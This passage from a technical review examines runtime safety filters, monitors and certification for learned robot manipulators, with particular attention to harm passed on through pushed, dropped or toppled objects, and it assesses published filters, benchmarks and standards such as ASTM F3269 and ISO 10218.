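In one of their examples, a box slides along the floor on one corner, as it might after a careless push, and hits a wall. If the model resolves the impacts with the wall and the floor together, and there is enough friction, the box comes to rest. If it resolves the impact with the wall first, the box turns, leaves the wall and keeps sliding. Most simulators choose one such outcome by a mathematical rule of thumb, such as symmetry, that has no physical basis. A policy trained in such a simulator may learn to rely on an outcome that would not reliably occur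 in reality.

Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, extend this to a disk that drops onto two others on the ground, forming a small tower. A widely used model predicts only that the tower comes to rest. Their model also produces outcomes in which the top disk stays in contact with only one lower disk, while the other lower disk rolls away or lifts off the ground.

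When something hits a stack or a full shelf, the shock passes through every existing contact at once, so one collision can cause simultaneous impacts even though two separate collisions almost never happen at exactly the same instant. A serious objection is that real materials deform, so a real collision has one outcome and the ambiguity belongs to the rigid model. Halm and Posa accept that rigid bodies are an approximation, but answer that predicting the real outcome would take impractically precise knowledge of materials, shapes and starting positions, because tiny differences change the order of the impacts.

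To address this, they calculate the whole set of plausible outcomes by repeatedly simulating the impact with randomly chosen sequences of small impulses and collecting the resulting velocities. They prove that the process ends and that enough samples approximate the full set as closely as desired, with any required probability. A monitor could in principle treat this set as a reachable set and approve a push only if every outcome in it is safe.

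The theorem guarantees that some number of samples is enough, but there is no method yet for calculating that number, and the available bounds were too loose to be practical in the examples. The set of possible outcomes often has gaps, as when a tower either stands or falls to one side, so an ordinary error margin around one predicted outcome does not represent it well. The model covers only impacts without rebound, which leaves out some real collisions.

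### When the robot stops and the object does not

Stopping is the usual fallback, and its safety proof assumes that a stationary robot is harmless. If a robot stops behind a cabinet that is rolling towards a person, the robot satisfies the proof's conditions, but the cabinet keeps moving.

If the robot brakes gently, slowing at no more than $\mu g$, the cabinet stays against it and both stop together. This makes the cabinet's position easier to predict, but the cabinet travels at least as far as it would have coasted alone. Only an earlier or slower push shortens its path.

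Sometimes stopping the robot causes the harm. If an arm carrying a full, 8 cm wide mug of hot coffee brakes at 2 m/s², the coffee at the front rises by about 8 mm, and by roughly twice that in the first slosh.

Many objects allow a better fallback than stopping. An arm steadying a leaning shelf should hold its position, and an arm carrying coffee should slow down gradually. The right choice depends on the object's current state. If the 1.8 m cabinet has tilted by less than about 12.5 degrees and is barely moving, the robot can back away and let it settle upright. Beyond that angle the cabinet falls forwards, and a robot that can only push from behind cannot stop it.

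## How far present methods cover indirect contact

To protect someone from a cabinet the robot is pushing, a monitor has to predict how the cabinet will move. Most present filters avoid this problem by keeping the robot from touching anything its task doesn't involve. A few go further and model an object's shape while the robot holds it, its tilt when the robot nudges it, or its whole motion in a simulator.

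### Protecting the arm alone

The filter in *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) protects only the arm itself. It assumes that the surrounding objects stay still, apart from occasional changes that the perception system reports. It describes each posture of the arm as a list of joint angles and uses a physics simulator to check whether a posture makes the arm hit itself or an object. For each motion that the policy proposes, the filter takes these steps:

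1. It draws 1,024 random postures close to the current one and checks them all.
2. From the postures that collide, it searches back towards the current posture for the last one that does not, and cuts off everything beyond that point.
3. It repeats this up to 12 times, until few enough of the sampled postures collide.
4. It shortens the proposed motion, without changing its direction, to fit inside the remaining region.

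If 12 rounds are not enough, a fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the region.

The theorem gives 99.5% confidence that colliding postures make up at most 2% of the region's volume. Treating this as a collision probability requires assuming that the policy picks its next posture from the region at random. Beaudin and colleagues consider that reasonable, but a policy that reaches for a can between other objects steers toward the crowded part of the region. The number of samples also looks too small. The theorem's formula requires at least 2,119 samples for these settings, and the 1,024 used support only about 92% confidence. The formula is conservative, so the true confidence is probably higher.

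The collision rates measured with X-Safe are much lower than 2%. In 200 simulated runs, a Franka arm picked a can out of a cluttered bin and dropped it into another bin. The arm was in collision in 31.3% of time steps without a filter. With X-Safe, this fell to 0.04% in the paper's table and 0.02% in its text, while the success rate fell from 73.3% to 66.4%. The filtered runs lasted 1,057 steps on average, so 0.04% is about 85 colliding steps across all 200 runs, which could all come from one run or from dozens.

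A real arm with a cylinder in the policy's usual path hit the cylinder in all 25 unfiltered runs and hit nothing in the 25 filtered runs. With only 25 filtered runs, the true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

X-Safe prevents indirect contact only by preventing direct contact. An arm that never touches the cabinet cannot push it into anyone. But the protected shape doesn't include the can in the gripper, so the can may hit objects that the arm avoids. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles such as people, and hazards such as spilled liquid, to future work.

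### Treating a held object as part of the arm

The usual test for such filters is SafeLIBERO, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. They took 16 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and put obstacles next to the target object or in the arm's path, which gave 32 scenarios and 1,600 runs. Their filter uses a vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle, then keeps an ellipsoid around the gripper apart from an ellipsoid around that obstacle. Their theorem covers the gripper and that one obstacle, provided the ellipsoids enclose them. It does not cover the forearm, the other obstacles or a held object that sticks out of the gripper's ellipsoid.

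Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it holds. Their sensors divide the workspace into occupied and free cells, and the filter computes a function $h$ on the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f \ \text{ with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}.$$

In two dimensions, the solution is shaped like an elastic sheet pinned along the obstacles' outlines and pushed up from below. The solution is smooth, positive in free space and zero at the obstacles, so it can serve as a control barrier function. The filter applies the barrier condition to several hundred points on the arm's surface.

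When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points on the surface of a box around the object. The proof that the object stays clear of obstacles has three steps:

1. The object is rigidly fixed to the gripper, so the points move with it and keep covering the box.
2. The filter enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between the points, and the barrier condition keeps each point out of the enlarged obstacles.
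3. The box therefore cannot touch a real obstacle, and neither can the object inside it.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested this on SafeLIBERO and also re-ran Hu and colleagues' filter with the correct obstacle labels in place of the vision-language model.

| Filter | Runs without a collision | Successful runs | Successful runs without a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
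| Hu and colleagues | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Modelling the held object accounts for 14.5 percentage points of VLPSA's gain. Collisions still occurred in 8.8% of runs with the filter, or about 140, although the theorem rules them out. Wilkinson and colleagues give three causes, each of which violates an assumption of the proof. Some obstacles were never visible to the cameras, and some held objects slipped. In other cases the arm touched the simulator's simplified collision shapes, which can extend beyond the visible objects, and then stopped following its commands accurately.

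VLPSA's collision-free share of 91.2% also depends on what counts as a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded contacts in which the visible shapes did not overlap and the obstacle did not move. This exclusion removed 11% of the unfiltered policy's collisions but 59% of VLPSA's. If these percentages refer to runs, counting every recorded contact would put the collision-free share at about 79% with VLPSA and 14% without a filter.

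### When the grasp slips

The proof no longer applies once the held object moves in the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues allow for some movement on their real arm by enlarging the box by a distance $d$, the furthest they assume any point of the object will move relative to the gripper. Long objects need a large $d$. If a board sticks out half a metre and turns 10 degrees in the gripper, its far end moves 8.7 cm. A $d$ of 2 cm would cover a turn of only about 2.3 degrees.

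If the robot drops the object, the added points no longer describe where it is. Cameras may still detect it as a new obstacle for the arm to avoid, but this doesn't protect a person underneath.

The hardware tests were demonstrations and did not measure a collision rate. In one, the arm twice put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way, and $h$ stayed positive throughout.

### The contacts that filters exempt

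A robot has to touch the object it picks up, so every such filter needs exceptions. VLPSA removes the boxes around the pick-up and placement targets from its map. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a shield that predicts how the gripper and the carried object will move during an action chunk, then executes only the part that stays clear of obstacles. The shield exempts the target, the surface under it and the destination. In Tabbara and colleagues' grasping task, the instruction designates one or two of three objects as obstacles, and the robot may hit the rest.

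| Filter | What it protects | What it keeps that away from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Your Model Already Knows* | The gripper | Objects it classifies as obstacles |
| Hu and colleagues | The gripper | One obstacle |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Gripper, wrist and forearm | One hazard |
| Beaudin and colleagues | The whole arm | The arm itself and all modelled objects |
| *CarryOn* | The gripper and the held object | All detected objects except those the task involves |
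| Tabbara and colleagues | The whole arm and the held object | Obstacles designated in words |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | The whole arm and the held object | Everything detected except the targets |

At best, these filters cover an object the robot holds firmly. None predicts where an object goes after the robot has pushed, dropped or toppled it. If the task is to push a cabinet, the cabinet is the target, so the filter exempts the contact that causes the danger.

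### Learning which nudges are safe

Jin and colleagues permit contact when a robot reaches into a crowded shelf, as long as no bottle tilts by more than 15 degrees.

Their theory starts with a learned contact model that predicts an object's next state $\hat o'$ from its present state $o$, the robot's state $r$ and the command. Let $r'$ be the robot's next state. The filter accepts a command if

$$h(r', \hat o') - \sigma \ \ge\ h(r, o) - \gamma(h(r, o)),$$

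where $\gamma$ limits how fast $h$ may fall, like $\alpha$ in the ordinary barrier condition, and $\sigma$ is a safety margin. The object's real next state $o'$ differs from the prediction by at most some error $\varepsilon$. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the object's state, then

$$h(r', o') \ \ge\ h(r', \hat o') - L\varepsilon.$$

A margin $\sigma$ of at least $L\varepsilon$ therefore covers the model's error, and the real object obeys the barrier condition too.

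The software uses a single network to estimate the barrier value directly from the robot's next position and each object's recent movements, which carry some information about its mass and friction. The filter runs this network once for each object and uses the lowest value, so computation grows only linearly with the number of objects. Jin and colleagues trained the network on simulated scenes with four bottles and tested it with up to 40.

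In 100 simulated runs at each density, with $\sigma$ set to 0.02, no bottle exceeded the limit in scenes with 4 or 10 bottles, but some did in scenes with 20 and 40. The largest tilt in those runs averaged 17.7 degrees with 20 bottles and 18.9 degrees with 40, compared with 68 and 46 degrees when the robot drove straight to its goal. The bottles were 10 cm wide and 20 cm tall, so if their weight is evenly distributed, they fall only beyond about 27 degrees, and most of these violations were probably wobbles rather than falls. The gripper moved only in a horizontal plane, and there were no tests on a real robot.

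### Whether the error bound can be known

These results are measured rates, because nobody has established the error bound $\varepsilon$. Jin and colleagues chose margins of 0.01 and 0.02 without calculating $L\varepsilon$, and compared the outcomes. The largest error observed in testing is only a lower bound on the maximum error, but the theorem requires an upper bound that holds for every object, state and command.

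Such a limit is hard to find even for the training bottles, whose static friction coefficients ranged from 0.5 to 0.7. By the same calculation as for the cabinet, a slow push at a height of 8.5 cm slides a bottle with a coefficient of 0.5 but tips one with a coefficient of 0.7. The network cannot distinguish the two bottles before the first touch, because their histories are identical until then. A crude bound on the error is about 7 degrees per step, since the gripper moves at most 1 cm per step in training and a slow push of 1 cm at that height tilts a bottle by about that much. But with a limit of 15 degrees, a margin that large would rule out most useful contact.

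The problem is worse for unseen objects, because every training bottle had the same shape and the network has no input for width or height. A bottle of the same height but half the width falls at 14 degrees, before it reaches the 15-degree limit. Jin and colleagues suggest giving the network the shape as an extra input. Engineers could then try to bound the error for a declared range of shapes, masses and frictions. A conformal bound from test pushes would not cover a new kind of object, because it holds only for objects that are exchangeable with the test objects.

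Combining the objects adds two more gaps. The network receives one object's history and the robot's position relative to that object, but nothing about the object's neighbours. If the robot pushes a row of bottles, the value for the last bottle does not reflect the risk until that bottle starts to move. The lowest value also does not guarantee that a safe command exists. With a bottle on either side of the gripper, there may be a safe command for each bottle but none that is safe for both.

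### Looking ahead with an exact simulator

The most complete model of an object is a simulation of everything it can touch. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how much such a simulation would help if it were perfect. The experiments used simulated robots, so the filter could copy the simulator's state and run the same physics forward.

The safety rules come mostly from *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A run is unsafe if an object outside the task moves more than 5 mm, a contact force exceeds 200 N, the arm hits itself, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees (30 in one group of tasks). Most of these rules concern objects, so they cover harm passed from one object to another.

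The policies contain some randomness, so the same images can lead to different action chunks. The filter uses this in each cycle:

1. It simulates the policy's chunk for half a second. If no rule is broken, the robot executes the first half of the chunk.
2. Otherwise, it simulates 15 alternative chunks from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations.
3. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback motions, one that lifts the gripper and one that lifts it and moves it away from the nearest object outside the task.

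The share of safe runs rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of three kitchen tasks, and the policy rarely succeeded at two of them. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4% to only 63.4%.

Even with perfect prediction, a filter cannot select a safe option from the policy if the policy offers none. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, when the policy's own chunk was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives was safe in 43% of cases. Much of the full filter's performance came from the fallback motions. Using them whenever the policy's chunk was unsafe, without comparing alternatives, came within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on the longer LIBERO-10 tasks.

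The gains are also measured rates without proof, and the filter looks only half a second ahead. A cabinet on castors that leaves the robot at 1 m/s rolls for about five seconds. The filter would detect the push at once under a rule against moving the cabinet, but not under a rule against hitting a person two metres away, because the collision would happen after that half-second. Comparing alternatives took 5 to 8 seconds on average, which is far too slow for a real robot.

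### Small errors in the object's position

On a real robot, the simulation would have to start from estimated positions. Bolla added random errors to the position of every object the robot was not touching. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss occurred because the errors made objects appear to have already moved more than 5 mm, so the filter could not flag a new violation. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

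Real position estimates performed worse than their median error would suggest. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects outside the task, but one estimate in ten was off by more than 3.4 mm. Using its estimates preserved 6.5 percentage points less of the gain than using positions with random errors of about the same median size. For the objects the robot was handling, one estimate in ten was off by more than 19.5 mm.

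Physical properties also matter. When Bolla changed the friction in the simulation by 10% on LIBERO-10, the filter picked a safe alternative in only 64% to 69% of the cases where one existed. With a median position error of 9.42 mm, it picked one in 82% of such cases. In Yu and colleagues' pushing experiments, wear alone changed the friction by up to 22%.

### Why detecting danger is easier than choosing

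Bolla also replaced the simulator with learned critics, networks that estimate how likely a chunk is to break a rule. Their accuracy is measured by the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe chunk gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The critics scored between 0.778 and 0.864 across all situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking the 16 chunks available in a single situation. A critic given only the state of the scene, without the proposed chunk, also scored 0.864 across all situations.

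For example, suppose 12 of 16 chunks would knock over a cup in a crowded scene, while all 16 are harmless in an empty one. A critic that gives every chunk in the crowded scene the same high score, and every chunk in the empty scene the same low score, reaches 0.9 overall. Its value within the crowded scene is only 0.5, because it cannot tell the 4 safe chunks from the 12 unsafe ones. It has learned which scenes are dangerous, so it can trigger an alarm, but it cannot choose a safe chunk.

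Choosing a safe chunk also takes more precision than detecting an unsafe one. One chunk may push an object 4 mm and another 6 mm, and only the second breaks the 5 mm rule. With a median position error of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe chunks almost perfectly, with a score of 0.95. But it picked a safe alternative in only 61% of cases, down from 100%, compared with 28% for random choice.

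Learned models that predict motion did no better than the critics. A video model predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm when assuming that nothing moved. More suitable data might help, since only 1,641 of the critics' 46,202 training situations included both safe and unsafe chunks. For now, a learned monitor of this kind is more credible for triggering a separate fallback than for identifying which push is safe.

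### How a benchmark decides which contacts are forbidden

A benchmark's collision rate depends on which contacts it counts. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules in unusual detail. Its software checks 20 safety rules, including one that forbids unintended contact, on recorded runs from the simulators RoboCasa365 and LIBERO.

The rule in RoboCasa365 covers only contacts that involve any part of the robot except its base, or the object it is holding. It permits some of these, such as the robot touching the object it is meant to handle, or a held object touching its destination or the surface it came from. It forbids any other such contact that lasts more than 20 consecutive frames, or just over a second.

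The rule covers contact between two objects only while the robot is holding one of them. If the robot pushes its target box into a vase, the robot is allowed to touch the box, and the rule does not cover the box hitting the vase. On LIBERO, the rule is coarser and covers only contact by the arm's links. Other rules cover part of what happens after the robot releases an object, for example by requiring a dropped object to come to rest on a suitable support within five seconds.

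The contact rule has no force threshold, so it measures how long a contact lasts rather than how much harm it could do. The 10 kg arm's 1,000 N impact with a stiff surface lasted 31 ms, less than one frame. SafeVLA-Bench mostly uses limits on force and movement instead. Applying both sets of rules to the same events gives different results.

| Event | SafeManip's contact rule | SafeVLA-Bench's rules |
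| --- | --- | --- |
| The arm rests lightly against a cupboard for two seconds | Violation | No violation |
| The arm hits the cupboard with 1,000 N for 31 ms | No violation | Violation, if the simulator records the peak |
| The robot pushes its target box, which moves a vase by 2 cm | No violation | Violation |

Force limits are also an imperfect measure of harm. Fan and colleagues describe their thresholds as stand-ins for use in simulation, and their scenes contain no people. A force of 200 N may not damage a wall, but the pointed corner in Kirschner and colleagues' tests cut the skin of a chicken drumstick at an average of 78 N.

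To check their software, Huang, Huynh and colleagues had a human reviewer examine all 81 violations it had flagged in recordings of human operators, and 19 cases it had passed. The reviewer agreed with the software every time. When they doubled the limit of 20 frames, agreement fell to 75%, which supports the original limit. These results are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly, but weak evidence about missed hazards, because the reviewer saw only 19 of the cases that had passed. Those cases would include any hard knock shorter than a second.

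## What certification would have to show

A theorem about a filter states what follows if its premises are true. A test result records what happened in particular trials. A certificate is an accountable body's statement that a particular machine, used in a particular way, meets a particular standard. (Control engineers also call some barrier functions "certificates", but those are pieces of mathematics and belong with the theorems.)

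The formula for the wheeled robot's stopping distance of 0.47 m is correct in every building, but the result depends on the brakes giving 2 m/s². A certifier has to decide whether they will do so on the customer's floor, with the heaviest load and after years of wear, and ten good stops on a dry floor are not enough to establish that.

### An argument for one robot cell

Engineers can organise the evidence as an assume-guarantee argument. Each component has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, and each assumption needs support from another component's guarantee or from evidence about the site. For example, the monitor's guarantee may assume that estimates of people's positions are accurate to within 5 cm. The perception system may guarantee that accuracy in adequate lighting. No component guarantees the lighting, so someone has to measure it at the site.

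Suppose the wheeled robot carries closed boxes along an aisle at up to 1.0 m/s, and people may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. In the worst case, it needs 0.7 seconds to react and stop. A person covers 1.12 m in that time, so the response must start when the two are at least 1.59 m apart, before any allowance for sensor error. An argument for this aisle could take the following form:

| Premise | Evidence before use | Check while the robot runs | Response if the check fails |
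| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The brakes give 2 m/s² | Emergency stops in this aisle with the heaviest load, worn brakes and a freshly mopped floor | A hard test stop at the start of each shift | Lower the speed limit or withdraw the robot |
| The controller cannot accelerate harder than 2 m/s² | Tests of the motor limits | Measured acceleration | Cut the drive and brake |
| The fallback acts within 0.1 s | Longest running time of every program between sensor and brake | Timestamps and an independent timer | Brake |
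| The sensors find every person in range | Trials with people who crouch, carry things or step out from behind shelves | A second sensor of a different type | Brake and wait for an operator |
| People walk no faster than 1.6 m/s | Observations on site and a ban on running | Speed of each tracked person | Brake earlier |
| The robot stays put once it has stopped | Parking-brake tests on the steepest part of the aisle | Wheel movement at standstill | Sound an alarm and apply a second brake |
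| The boxes stay on the robot | Tests of the latch under full braking | Latch and weight sensors | Refuse to move, or stop gently |
| The safety rule covers every hazard | Risk assessment with the people who work there | Reports of near misses | Suspend operation and revise the rule |

The robot can continue safely after some failures. If a test stop achieves a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s², lowering the speed limit to 0.76 m/s restores the guarantee at the same 1.59 m distance. The last premise has no automatic check, because sensors can be set up to detect only hazards that someone has thought of.

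### Checking the premises while the robot runs

The automatic checks in the table are assumption monitors, which test for signs that one of the premises is false. The monitor that approves commands relies on those premises without testing them.

The simplest check uses timestamps to catch stale observations. Each timestamp has to record when the sensor took the measurement, because a timestamp added when the data reaches the computer leaves out the delay in the camera and network.

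A second check uses the prediction residual, the difference between the state the model predicted and the state the sensors then measured. A third uses the uncertainty that many state estimators output with each estimate. If that uncertainty exceeds the allowance in the safety margin, the robot should slow down. But the estimator can only account for errors that its own model includes, so a misaligned camera can lead it to output a wrong position with low uncertainty.

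The fallback itself can also be checked. For a wheeled robot, this means checking the brake's condition and the free floor ahead. The check is much harder for a humanoid, and Sun and colleagues needed a trained network to estimate whether a stop would succeed.

### Small residuals and late warnings

A large residual is evidence against a model, but small residuals show only that the model is accurate for the motions the robot has been making. Those may not include the motion that matters in an emergency.

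Residuals, the differences between predicted and measured motion, can stay small even when the assumed dynamics are wrong, if the robot never does anything that tests them. Suppose a wheeled robot is assumed to brake at up to 2 m/s², but is on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1, where it can brake at no more than 0.98 m/s². If its learned controller only ever brakes at 0.5 m/s², the residuals stay near zero for months. The same problem arises with objects, since a cabinet on castors and a cabinet on rubber feet both stand still as predicted until the robot pushes them. Residuals can also be small because the prediction and the check share an error, as in the two world-model filters that failed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

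Even a correct warning may come too late. Suppose the brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², and the robot starts its response 0.47 m from a person who is standing still. When the brakes act, it is moving at 1.2 m/s with 0.36 m left. If the speed sensor is so noisy that the monitor can't detect weak brakes until the measured speed differs from the expected speed by 0.1 m/s, detection takes another 0.1 seconds. By then the robot has 0.25 m left and needs 0.61 m to stop.

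An assumption monitor is useful only if detection and response both finish before the last chance to act. A hard braking test in an empty area gives an earlier warning, but only about the floor in that area.

### When policy and safeguard fail together

Redundancy helps much less when the two systems share a weakness. Suppose the policy fails to react to a person in one encounter out of 1,000, and the safeguard misses the person equally often. If these failures are independent, both systems fail in one encounter out of a million. If a tenth of each system's failures have a common cause, such as fog on a camera that feeds both, both systems fail in about one encounter out of 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

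An overloaded processor can have the same effect if it runs the policy, the safety check and the assumption monitors, because it delays all of them at once. A certifier should therefore trace the sensors, computers, clocks and power supplies that each safeguard depends on, and count two safeguards as independent only if they share none of these.

### Combining the checks into one confidence value

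*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes estimating how likely it is, as a system runs, that an earlier safety proof still applies. Each assumption behind the proof gets a monitor that outputs a verdict and a confidence in that verdict. A formula then combines these values into a single value for the whole system.

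Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its obstacle detector makes no mistakes. When the detector reports nothing, the relevant mistake is a missed obstacle, and when it reports an obstacle, the relevant mistakes are a false alarm or a wrong distance. Including only the assumptions relevant to the current situation keeps the overall confidence from being needlessly low.

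Certifiers would have to check the formula as carefully as the monitors. The printed version swaps the assumptions about missed obstacles and false alarms, which contradicts the explanation beside it. A monitor built from it would check for false alarms in the cases where it should check for missed obstacles.

Even with the right formula, the vehicle can't directly check the assumption that a measured distance is within some error of the true distance, because it never learns the true distance. Murky water can also cause missed obstacles and wrong distances at once, so the assumptions are correlated and multiplying their separate probabilities would be wrong. Adding the failure probabilities always gives a valid upper bound on the chance that at least one assumption fails. If each of the eight assumptions in the aisle has at most a 1% chance of failing, that bound is 8%.

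The resulting 92% is a lower bound on the probability of safety, because a robot may stay safe even when an assumption is false. The bound holds only if the list of assumptions is complete and each probability is accurate. Even then, 92% is far too weak to support a claim of one dangerous failure in a million hours. Ruchkin and colleagues present a plan without experimental results, and they do not specify how the vehicle should react when confidence drops. I expect the separate warnings to be more useful to an operator than the combined number, since a wet floor and a slow computer require different responses.

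### Refusing tasks outside a validated range

A robot can also decline a task before starting it. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (Huerkamp, Dech and Beetz, 2026) proposes that engineers declare in advance which tasks, environments and robots a guarantee covers and which physics model it uses. They would also declare a validity interval for each physical parameter, which is the range over which they trust that model. If the robot's estimate of a parameter falls outside its interval, the system reports that the task is out of scope and abstains.

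For the cabinet that a robot pushes at a height of 0.5 m, the interval would be the range of friction coefficients from 0.20 to 0.40, in which the cabinet neither runs ahead nor tips. An estimate of 0.25 lies inside this interval, but if it may be off by 0.1, the true value could be 0.15, and the cabinet would run ahead when the robot brakes. The whole range of error has to fit inside the interval, which is a stricter requirement than the proposed rule.

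The robot may need to give an object a test push just to get the estimate, because an image can leave the object's mass and friction uncertain, as Gao and colleagues point out.

Huerkamp and colleagues demonstrated their proposal on doors and drawers in two kitchens, with models of three robots. In one kitchen, two of the robots could open 22 of 27 containers and the third could open 19. The physics model covered only how the parts move, so the validity intervals were limits on joint position, speed and acceleration, not on mass or friction. The researchers acknowledge that a door glued shut would pass their tests.

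The tests as written check whether the final state satisfies the request, whether the motion would produce that state, and whether the robot can perform the motion without exceeding its limits or hitting itself. None of them covers bystanders, so a motion that opens a cabinet door into somebody could pass all three. Abstention is still a sound principle for indirect contact, but the declared scope has to include nearby people as well as the cabinet.

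### How much testing would be needed

A validity interval needs test data behind it, and so do most of the other premises. If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

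To show a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours of operation without such a failure. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand robots would take 125 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so the count must restart if the policy is retrained or the robots move to a different kind of building.

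Runtime assurance can reduce this burden considerably. Suppose the policy needs rescuing once every 100 hours. To meet the same target, the safeguard may fail in at most one out of 10,000 rescues. Showing this takes about 30,000 successful rescues, or 500 hours of testing if engineers can provoke an emergency every minute. The provoked emergencies must resemble real ones, though, and a retrained policy may need rescuing more often or in new ways.

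Indirect contact makes it much harder to choose representative tests. Fifty objects, 5 floors and 20 arrangements give 5,000 combinations. Showing a failure probability below one in a thousand for each would take 3,000 trials per combination, or 15 million in total. Testing a random sample requires fewer trials, but it bounds only the average failure probability over the cases sampled. Homes and shops also add new objects every week, and pushing old furniture, however many times, doesn't show how a new shelf will fall.

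### What standards and law require

Aviation has the most direct model for certifying a runtime safeguard. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, covers unmanned aircraft that contain functions nobody has assured by the usual methods, including machine learning. Its requirements apply mainly to the trusted parts around the unassured function, and it is meant to let designers upgrade that function after certification with few changes to the approval. ASTM lists this edition as active.

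The designer must calculate where the protection works:

$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}} = D_{\mathrm{RF}} \cap D_{\mathrm{M}}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{RF}}$ contains the operating conditions in which at least one fallback is assured to keep the system safe, and $D_{\mathrm{M}}$ contains those in which at least one monitor is assured to detect misbehaviour. The designer must ensure that the system is used only in conditions that belong to both sets. This overlap is similar to a validity interval.

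ASTM also requires designers to quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and to check all data for consistency. The component that supplies the data must report its accuracy and latency, and the fallback's output must be available when the monitor selects it. The standard permits monitors that use different methods and inputs but does not require them. It leaves hardware and software integration to other processes, so a designer has to look elsewhere for rules on shared processors. It contains nothing specific to pushed objects, so to apply it to the cabinet, a designer would have to count the cabinet as part of the system whose behaviour must be bounded.

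The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration with tools, workpieces and other machinery. According to *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, from the information website Humanoid Liability, Part 2 refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "cobots". That wording fits the evidence on injuries, since the same arm can be acceptable with a padded gripper and dangerous with a knife. But BSI, the British standards body, notes that neither part addresses the risks of a robot that moves around.

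A humanoid therefore needs a further standard. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is meant to cover all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse. The committee draft excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as acids or molten metal. It also leaves the integration of complete applications to Part 2, which has yet to be developed and will probably cover most questions about tools and workpieces. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by working group member Novanta, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that the text is also planned as a European standard.

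Standards are often voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is law. It set 20 January 2027 as its date of application. It prohibits machines with "self-evolving" behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, which in effect requires bounds on a learned controller. An independent body must assess any machine learning of this kind that performs a safety function. It is debatable whether that includes a network that stops learning before it is sold. Control systems must also prevent a piece held by the machine from falling or being ejected. This covers the dropped bottle, while a pushed cabinet comes under the manufacturer's general duty to assess foreseeable risks.

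周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for Xinhua that China's industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. These are plans to write standards, so they do not yet settle what a runtime safeguard must do. More broadly, Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

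### A factory cell with a narrow task

Manufacturers can simplify a safety case by restricting what the robot does. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that worked without a fence on an electric-motor production line in Pohang, South Korea. It picked up motors, inserted three cables into each and soldered them. In 5 hours and 10 minutes it produced 108 motors, and 2 of the 324 insertion-and-soldering operations failed.

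Learned controllers handled only the grasp, the insertion and the approach of the soldering iron. A conventional program fixed the order of the steps, and engineers had taught the other motions in advance. During insertion and soldering, the learned controller could shift the tool but not rotate it. The cell contained a known kind of motor, known cables and fixed equipment, and the arms' working ends stayed between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor. A worker came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload.

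Because so much was fixed, Kim and colleagues could calculate the impact energy of the motions the robot actually made. At the reduced speed it used near people, 70% of normal, the worst case was 0.295 J. This is below the blunt-contact limits taken from SARA shield for the hand, arm and chest, but 2.7 times the 0.11 J limit for the face. They consider contact with the head unlikely because the arms work below head height, but a certifier might ask about a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped cable. Reducing the speed to about 43% of normal would bring the worst case down to roughly the face limit.

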